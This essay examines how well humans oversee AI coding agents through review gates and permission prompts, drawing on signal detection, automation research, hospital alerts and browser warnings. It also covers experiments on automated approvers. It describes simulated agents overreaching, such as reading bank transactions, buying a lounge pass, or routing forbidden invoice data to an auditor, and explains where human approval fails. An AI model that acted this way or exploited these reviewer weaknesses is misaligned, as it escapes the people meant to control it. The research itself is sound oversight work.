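So far h has been a fixed number, but in practice people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. Signal detection theory partly explains why. In this theory, a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each change looks. Bad changes look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with good ones, so the reviewer needs a threshold for objecting, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones. A reviewer who raises the criterion will miss more bad changes even if their sensitivity stays the same.

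The criterion that minimises expected cost is to object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad change as from a good one:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong objection / loss from a miss)

Suppose a reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for good changes and one for bad, and that at β = 1 the reviewer catches 84% of bad changes and wrongly objects to 16% of good ones. If one change in 500 is bad, a wrong objection takes 10 minutes, and the developer loses 120 minutes when a bad change is missed, β is about 42 and the reviewer catches only 19% of bad changes. If the loss is instead the shop's 5,000 minutes, β returns to about 1 and the reviewer catches 84%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

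Psychologists have tested how the rarity of targets affects people's ability to spot them in images. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more among untrained observers in some studies where at most 10% of images contained a target. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, examines the effect as a shift in the criterion for reporting a target.

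Tiredness and boredom explain only some of these misses. According to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, attention can decline after as little as ten minutes of simple monitoring. But when researchers mix a common target with a rare one in the same session, so that people should be equally alert for both, they still tend to miss more of the rare ones. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes answer "absent" too quickly because they have fallen into the rhythm of giving that response. A reviewer who has pressed "Approve" thirty times in a row could easily press it again too quickly for the same reason.

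Remedies have been disappointing. One set of experiments tried seven, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and they also produced more false alarms. This gives some support to using seeded faults for training, which is separate from using them to estimate a catch rate, but only if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. It does not support a compulsory delay before the approve button works. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its subtitle that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

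Reading code differs from all of these tasks in two ways. The shop's reviewer can't search for a missing Swiss exception by its appearance, as a baggage screener can search for a knife. The reviewer can also run tests and ask the agent questions, which a person looking at a single image can't do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators had stopped controlling a system by hand and now watched a computer do it. Designers who distrust people automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operators must then take over when something unusual happens, although they have had less practice than before.

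Bainbridge's argument about skill applies readily to software. Operators remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, and some arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A developer who has only ever approved an agent's changes to the shop's checkout code lacks the years of such knowledge that the developer who wrote it brings to a review.

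Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor at all, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Experiments on people who approve agent actions have since measured a decline over a session. This limit applies better to a developer watching an agent run than to one reading a diff. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance studies use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A diff also stays in view until the developer moves on.

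Her harder objection is that if a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than people, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general claim about coding agents. The shop's colleague knows something about Swiss customers that the agent doesn't, and can catch the mistake without being the better programmer. Her objection is much stronger when the only possible faults in a change are technical ones that the agent would find more easily.

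She also warned about the usual remedies. Requiring operators to keep a log did not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory review comment can fail in the same way. She thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. A software team can plant faults in code without this problem if it tells reviewers that it plants them and removes them before release. Her suggestions included a short period of manual control in each shift. For a software team, that would mean writing some code by hand, which would reduce output.

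### How skipping becomes normal

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had unexpectedly damaged seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, and after each analysis the engineers accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had largely followed their organisation's procedures, although people often use her phrase for knowing rule-breaking.

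The same process can occur at a review gate. A reviewer approves a few small changes without reading them, and nothing goes wrong. After a month the team has an unwritten rule that small changes don't need reading, and people begin to count migrations as small. If one change in 500 is bad, a developer who skips review 100 times has an 82% chance of never letting a bad one through. Most people who skip the gate therefore conclude from experience that skipping is safe. The few who find out otherwise may do so only after the damage is serious.

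Ordinary reports can hide this erosion. Suppose 100 changes reach the shared branch in a month and 20 of them bypass the gate. A compliance report that counts only the 80 that went through pull requests shows 100% approval, when the true figure is 80%. If another 20 changes bypass the gate the next month, the report still shows 100%.

The remaining reviews even get faster. In the earlier queue with 9 arrivals a day, diverting a fifth of them leaves 7.2, and the average time falls from one day to about 0.36 days. A manager who looks at approvals and review times would conclude that the process had improved. To see the problem, someone has to list every change that reached the shared branch and check which ones were reviewed.

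However, a bypass isn't always a sign of decay. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. An engineer who skips a review in a real emergency is using judgment that a fixed rule can't supply, and a count of bypasses doesn't show that judgment.

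### Oversight on paper

Ben Green argues that a weak human check on an algorithm can be worse than openly having none. Green (2021) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. The agency and its supplier then avoid fixing the algorithm, and that person can be blamed when it fails.

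A software team can fall into the same pattern. It might let an agent write migrations because a colleague must approve them, even though that colleague has twenty approvals to give before lunch. If a migration then puts the wrong currencies into production, the record will include the approver's name but not the workload the team had assigned, which made a careful review unlikely.

Green proposes oversight by institutions instead of reliance on individual overseers. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

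Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept that oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they attribute this to poor design. They define oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone does not count. An overseer needs to understand when to act and have the means to do so, along with enough time, training and organisational support. They also spread the work over several layers. In the shop, one person would reject individual migrations in real time, another would look for patterns across months of migrations and change the agent's instructions, and a third would check that the team met its legal and contractual duties.

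*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly sets out conditions for effective oversight, addressing both advocates and critics of oversight. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, comes close to Green's diagnosis but still tries to make oversight work. It warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

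Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. Green wants evidence before an agency adopts the algorithm, whereas a design framework can be applied to a system already in use. His argument is strongest for government decisions about benefits or policing, where the people affected have no say and a wrong decision may be hard to reverse. A software team can easily test its reviewers and can often roll back a mistake, so the reply is more convincing for software, but only if the team runs those tests.

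### Drug alerts and emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have used software warnings that interrupt doctors for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies, and against usual doses. If a rule matches, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts in many hospitals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts on 92,272 inpatient orders at one hospital, where doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. The earlier studies it cites found override rates from 58% to 96%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, gives a median override rate of 87% for such alerts.

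Doctors can override alerts at these rates and still usually be right. The December 2025 review describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later found to be clinically insignificant. A doctor there could have overridden about 44 of the 48 with good reason. The danger is that doctors will also override the other four, which look much the same. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes how overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss true warnings. The medical centre replaced its system with more selective alerts, which reduced the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them.

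Some hospitals report much lower rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that in a Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts, doctors overrode about 22% in the emergency room and 29% in outpatient clinics. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break those drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of these warnings. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by the study's figures, 4% for everyone else. Perhaps the doctors reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. They may also have been renewing familiar prescriptions without much thought, and the counts fit either explanation.

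The inspection model fits this evidence fairly well. Where most alerts are false, p is small and checking carefully is rarely worth the effort. Selective alerts raise p, and doctors take more notice of them. For a software team, the closest equivalent is an AI reviewer that comments on every pull request. The comparison is weaker for rejecting an agent's code. A doctor who overrides an alert carries on with their own decision, whereas a developer who rejects a migration stops somebody else's work and has to explain why. Drug alerts also come from fixed rules that repeat the same warning for the same pair of drugs, while an AI reviewer can explain why a particular change is a problem.

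Hospitals also provide the best-known evidence on emergency paths. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff normally saw only the records their role allowed, but they could use an exception mechanism when care did not follow the expected pattern. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that its uses were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The finding is twenty years old and comes from a single system with extensive use of exceptions, so it does not show how often staff use such mechanisms elsewhere.

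Frequent exceptions suggest that the normal rules do not fit the work. If a nurse needs an exception for an ordinary patient transfer, the hospital should change the rule, because routine exceptions in the log make suspicious ones harder to find. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) requires care providers to follow up their logs systematically, according to its *Systematic follow-ups of logs*. They can do this only if someone has time to read the logs.

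A software team is better placed to do this than a hospital. It may have only a few bypasses a week, and each leaves a diff that a colleague can examine the next morning. An auditor can see from a hospital's log that someone opened a record, but may struggle to find out whether they needed to. However, an unreviewed migration can destroy information before anyone checks the log, whereas opening a patient's record only exposes it.

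### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied whether people heed browser warnings. They observed 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, using data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of dangerous sites. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify a site's identity, which may mean an attack but often means the site is misconfigured. For every warning they studied, the user could leave the page or click through.

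| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued | Clicks to continue in Firefox | Clicks to continue in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | 1 | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | 1 | 2 |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% | 3 | 1 |

The pattern supports the inspection model's account of p. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people heeded them. SSL warnings were often false, and people clicked through them much more often. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through a false warning may be safe and rational, but add that many false warnings can train people to ignore the true ones.

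The results also show signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, against 57.4% for an expired certificate, and they clicked through the common error faster. Of the Chrome users who clicked through any SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Users who left took longer, with 47% gone within 3.5 seconds. Neither group typically spent close to the 12 seconds that the shop's developer could justify spending on a careful look.

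Extra clicks were a poor deterrent. Chrome's designers had added a second click to the malware and phishing warnings to discourage people from continuing, but Chrome users still continued more often than Firefox users, who needed only one click. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and that additional clicks rarely change it. They did not design the study to test this, and a much more laborious procedure might still deter people, but adding a second confirmation to a team's bypass button would probably deter few.

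Part of the gap between the browsers' SSL click-through rates came from how often they showed the warning. Firefox remembers an exception by default, whereas Chrome at that time asked on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving identically in both. Stored approvals in a coding agent can distort an override rate in the same way, because a single "always allow" removes many later decisions from the count.

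Technical skill may not make developers more likely to heed warnings. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux doesn't protect users from phishing, so Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be more willing to take the risk. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later found that a user's browsing history also affects whether they click through that warning.

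A browser user who ignores a warning mostly endangers their own computer and accounts, whereas the shop's developer bears very little of the loss from a bad decision. Under the inspection model, developers would therefore have less reason than browser users to take care, so the encouraging malware figures may not apply to a review gate.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights a lamp and calls a team leader. The worker does not need to be certain. Lean Blog (2014), written by an advocate of Toyota's methods, reports that the leader arrives within seconds to help, "not yelling". Toyota has replaced the cords with wireless buttons in some plants, according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Swaps Factory Andon Cord for Wireless Buttons*.

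When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the car keeps moving to a fixed position, and the line stops there only if the worker and the leader have not solved the problem by then. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the delay gives the supervisor time to resolve the issue and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop.

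Most false alarms therefore lead only to a short conversation. Signal detection theory predicts that this will make people more willing to object. In the earlier example, the reviewer who bore a loss of 120 minutes and spent 10 minutes on each wrong objection caught 19% of bad changes. If a wrong objection takes one minute, β falls from about 42 to about 4, and the same reviewer, with the same skill and share of the loss, catches 61%. The shop would catch three times as many bad changes while wrongly questioning about 4% of good ones, at a minute each.

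The available figures suggest that Toyota's workers pull the cord often, but they are unreliable. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) cites a BBC report of about 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, against two at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. That article dates the report to 2008, but Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) dates it to 2007. Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, cites the company's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 pulls a day at Toyota's Kentucky operation, which would be more than ten times the BBC's rate. The sources may describe different years or count different things, since workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts.

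Lean Blog attributes the contrast with Ford to fear and mistrust among Ford's workers. That is plausible, since a new plant is likely to have many problems, but the number of cord pulls cannot prove it. Gemba Academy quotes Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, as saying that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A team whose reviewers never reject an agent's work faces the same uncertainty.

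The shop could copy parts of this design, for example by giving reviewers a button to question a migration. Pressing it would call the code owner and hold back the release while other work continued. But a Toyota worker inspects a physical car with a leader standing nearby, and the car reaches the fixed position in about a minute. The shop's code owner may be asleep, and no moving line forces anyone to settle the question.

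## Controlled experiments on human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The experiment tested the prompts directly, whereas studies of hospital alerts and browser warnings test only something similar.

### The 1,053-tester study

A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated approver on the same commands.

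The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the approver blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the approver allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
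| Approver allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the approver stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This was only 0.6 percentage points more than the approver stopped alone, but 76 points more than the testers stopped alone.

The human check added so little mainly because the testers stopped few commands of any kind. They also stopped a smaller share of the commands the approver wrongly allowed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the approver's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Perhaps both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders cannot check this.

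The 0.6 points measure what these testers contributed under these conditions. A developer who reads every prompt could contribute much more. For example, someone who stopped 80% of the commands that the approver allowed would have raised the total to 97.8%.

Ordinary developers might not do as badly as these testers. Anthropic sells the approver, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working in their own code and lost nothing if a command wrecked the project, so the inspection model predicts that they would barely look, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them check more carefully. It is also unclear how much programming they normally do, since Anthropic's text calls them professional testers and the chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them developers.

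Each tester saw only one planted command, an obvious one. The shop's migration would be harder to judge because only the database address reveals the danger. The approver missed 11% of the commands in this test, compared with 17% in Anthropic's earlier, much smaller test on real cases of overreach, which is consistent with real cases being harder.

The comparison also doesn't include how often safe commands were wrongly blocked, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The approver's low rate of false alarms on employees' sessions suggests that it did not win by blocking too much, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the testers.

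The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on vigilance and rare targets, but the evidence is weakened because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group or say whether it randomised the timing. The testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked fastest.

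The study still supports the limited conclusion that a team should not rely on prompts as its only protection against a destructive command when those prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. The approver is very likely an improvement for somebody who already approves by habit. The study doesn't show that a careful developer working on a production system adds nothing, or that the approver is safe enough to use alone on such a system.

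It also says little about pull requests, because their reviewers can choose when to read and can see the whole change.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

If people approve dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

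One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. In a second group, a language model allowed eight of the 11 harmless actions and sent the rest to the participant, along with all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the first group, even though they saw fewer harmless prompts. The session was short, so this doesn't rule out a benefit for somebody who sees hundreds of prompts a day. It does show that when an automated approver refers doubtful cases to a person, the protection depends on how well that person decides.

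A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 40% of the overreach. After adjustment, this was 20.1 percentage points less than in the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the group with the model was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

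The rules failed mostly because people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that those rules referred to them. The few "never" rules blocked another 31 actions without anyone having to notice them. A software team that wants to prevent force-pushes would do better to deny them outright than to add a prompt, provided it can do without exceptions.

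The standing rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time. People who decided every action spent 142 seconds in total, while those who wrote rules spent 129, including the time to write them. This difference could easily be due to chance. The rules might save more time with more actions. Both groups reported similar levels of control, even though the rules let more overreach through.

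Two features of the study weaken the comparison. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so the groups are not fully randomised. Some of the "overreach" was also arguably welcome. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. Among coding agents, dropping a database table without permission is more clearly a failure, but updating a neighbouring test might also be welcome.

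### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Experiments on code review usually test what changes a reviewer's judgment, and only some measure whether the judgment was right. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. Its 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. The experimenters varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the suggestion was labeled as human or AI, and whether it was correct.

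Reviewers accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and neither did its interaction with complexity. This gives a team little reason to expect that marking a pull request as AI-written will make reviewers catch more faults, though it doesn't prove that labels never matter. Splitting a complicated change into simpler ones looks more promising, although the experiment did not test this.

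Labelling code as AI-written can make reviewers look at it for longer without making them review it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without the label. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer on labelled passages when the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many of them the reviewers found, so the study does not show whether the extra time was useful.

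The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 used it in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. Such a check could help with the shop's migration if the prompt included customers' countries. But if the prompt was only "fill in missing currency values", the code would satisfy it and the check could falsely reassure the reviewer.

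In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence on labelling code as machine-written is mixed and depends on the task and on what researchers measure. They describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students validated and repaired AI-generated code. Students who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. According to Jarmak, their mental workload also rose. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before modern language models.

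Explanatory text can also affect whether people use AI-written code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript with or without AI-generated comments, and compared the code they submitted with the AI's proposal. The comments significantly influenced how much of the code people adopted, whatever their expertise. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's description of its own change may be open to the same influence.

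### Starting from an AI review

AI reviewers could find faults that a human reviewer would miss, but they could also direct the reviewer's attention to the wrong place. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested both possibilities with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience and completed 72 reviews. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, six in Java and six in Python. Most concerned structure or documentation, and the rest were functional defects.

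Each developer was due to review one program unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a supposedly automated review that correctly identified every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it.

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported more low-severity problems than developers who worked unaided, but no more high-severity ones. They also focused on the places where the AI had commented. In the shop, an AI reviewer that objected to a variable name in the migration could draw the colleague's attention away from "EUR".

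GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so a new AI reviewer would probably find more of the serious faults. It may still influence where people look, because even the flawless review concentrated their attention in the same way. This does no harm when the review is flawless, but when a good review misses some faults, they are in the places where the person is least likely to look.

Neither kind of AI review made developers more confident. Neither saved them time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. This weakens the case for using AI to shorten human review, at least for unfamiliar programs of a few hundred lines. A team could still have an AI reviewer look for faults before a person starts reviewing, and judge it by what the two find together.

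Developers may prefer the AI review arrangement that steers them most. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two AI review tools on real work at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One tool presented its review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. The trial measured preference, so it doesn't show which tool helped them catch more problems.

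### Making people think first

A team could instead hide the AI's comments until the reviewer has written down an opinion. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs on people who received AI advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

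Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The same review covers five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A forced pause slows checking without making it easier, which is another reason to expect little from a compulsory delay.

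Giving the reviewer useful information to read during the extra time is more promising. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

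The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
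| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People caught 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest screen and about 76% with the fullest. The median decision also took twice as long, workload scores rose from 27 to 43, and people refused a few more safe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People using the organised screen were faster than those reading the log and approved no more unsafe requests, so extra time alone probably does not explain the better decisions.

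The inspection model can show when the fullest screen would be worth using. Compared with the plainest, it takes 0.28 minutes longer per request, catches 30.8 points more of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuses 5.8 points more of the safe ones. If a wrong refusal takes 10 minutes to sort out, as in the earlier example, and nearly all requests are safe, the fullest screen pays when

0.308 × p × L > 0.28 + 0.058 × 10

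With the shop's loss of 5,000 minutes, it saves more time than it takes if at least one request in about 1,800 is unsafe. With the developer's loss of 120 minutes, the threshold is one in 43. Wrong refusals account for two-thirds of the added time, so making them quick to correct matters more than saving a few seconds of reading. If each took a minute to correct, the shop's threshold would fall to about one in 4,500. These figures are rough because the increase in wrong refusals was only 7 out of 120 and could be due to chance.

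These results are probably also optimistic. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The volunteers came from social media and had no other work to finish. The screen always stated the consequence correctly, but the software that would have to work it out in practice detected only 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the organised screen.

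Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show whether the benefit would last in daily use. Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts, more than four times as many as Hossain's volunteers judged. Developers who notice a consequence statement on the first day could be clicking past it within a month. A team could test this by giving the fuller screen to a random half of its developers, planting faults for several months, and comparing the two groups' catch rates at the start and the end.

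## Company records of approvals and reviews

Experiments on approval last minutes or hours, and participants usually lose nothing if a bad change gets through. Company records cover months of paid work on real systems. They show who approved what, but seldom whether the approval was a mistake, because nobody planted known faults in the work.

### Twice the output and twice the load

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so most companies would probably see smaller gains.

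Because developers there started using AI at different times, he and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after first use with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The difference measures the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Flat output in the months before developers started supports this assumption, but an eager developer could have begun working differently in the same month they started using AI.

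Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, AI increased them 1.46-fold, with a rise of about 12% when a developer started using the tools and a further gain as they used them more. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, and the two lowest, which come from the methods with the strictest rules for who counts as a comparison, are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

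These causal estimates cover only output. For review across the company, He and colleagues have one series of monthly figures from a period when AI use grew, and no comparison group. They therefore can't separate the effect of AI-written code from that of other decisions, such as the company's introduction of AI reviewers.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The last column of this table multiplies the later shares by 3.1, and subtraction gives the figures for silent approvals and for no human review.

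| Human review received | Earlier share | Later share | Later number for every 100 earlier pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 310 |

At this company, the number of pull requests with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore handled the extra work almost entirely through these approvals, and about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

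AI reviewers covered many of the pull requests that no person reviewed. The share of all pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, so at least half of the later ones must have had both human and AI reviews. At least 16% had only an AI review, and at most 16% had neither.

The company's records don't show how carefully people read the changes they approved without comment. Some reviewers may have left no comments because an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points, or because they had talked with the author elsewhere.

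### Reverts, fixes and incidents

Thinner review does not seem to have let through many more bad changes. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. After an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These authors seem to have been doing more work in general, not repairs in particular.

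The steady share of reverted changes is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and anyone who wants to hand routine approval to software can fairly cite it. But the company had three times as many pull requests, so it was reverting considerably more changes than before, and customers are affected by the number of faults that reach them.

Both measures also miss many problems. The follow-up test counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. If a Swiss customer of the shop complained about an invoice a month after the migration and a different developer corrected the data by hand, the correction would count as neither a revert nor a follow-up fix. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or reported bugs, and did not compare reverts of silently approved changes with reverts of changes that a person had discussed.

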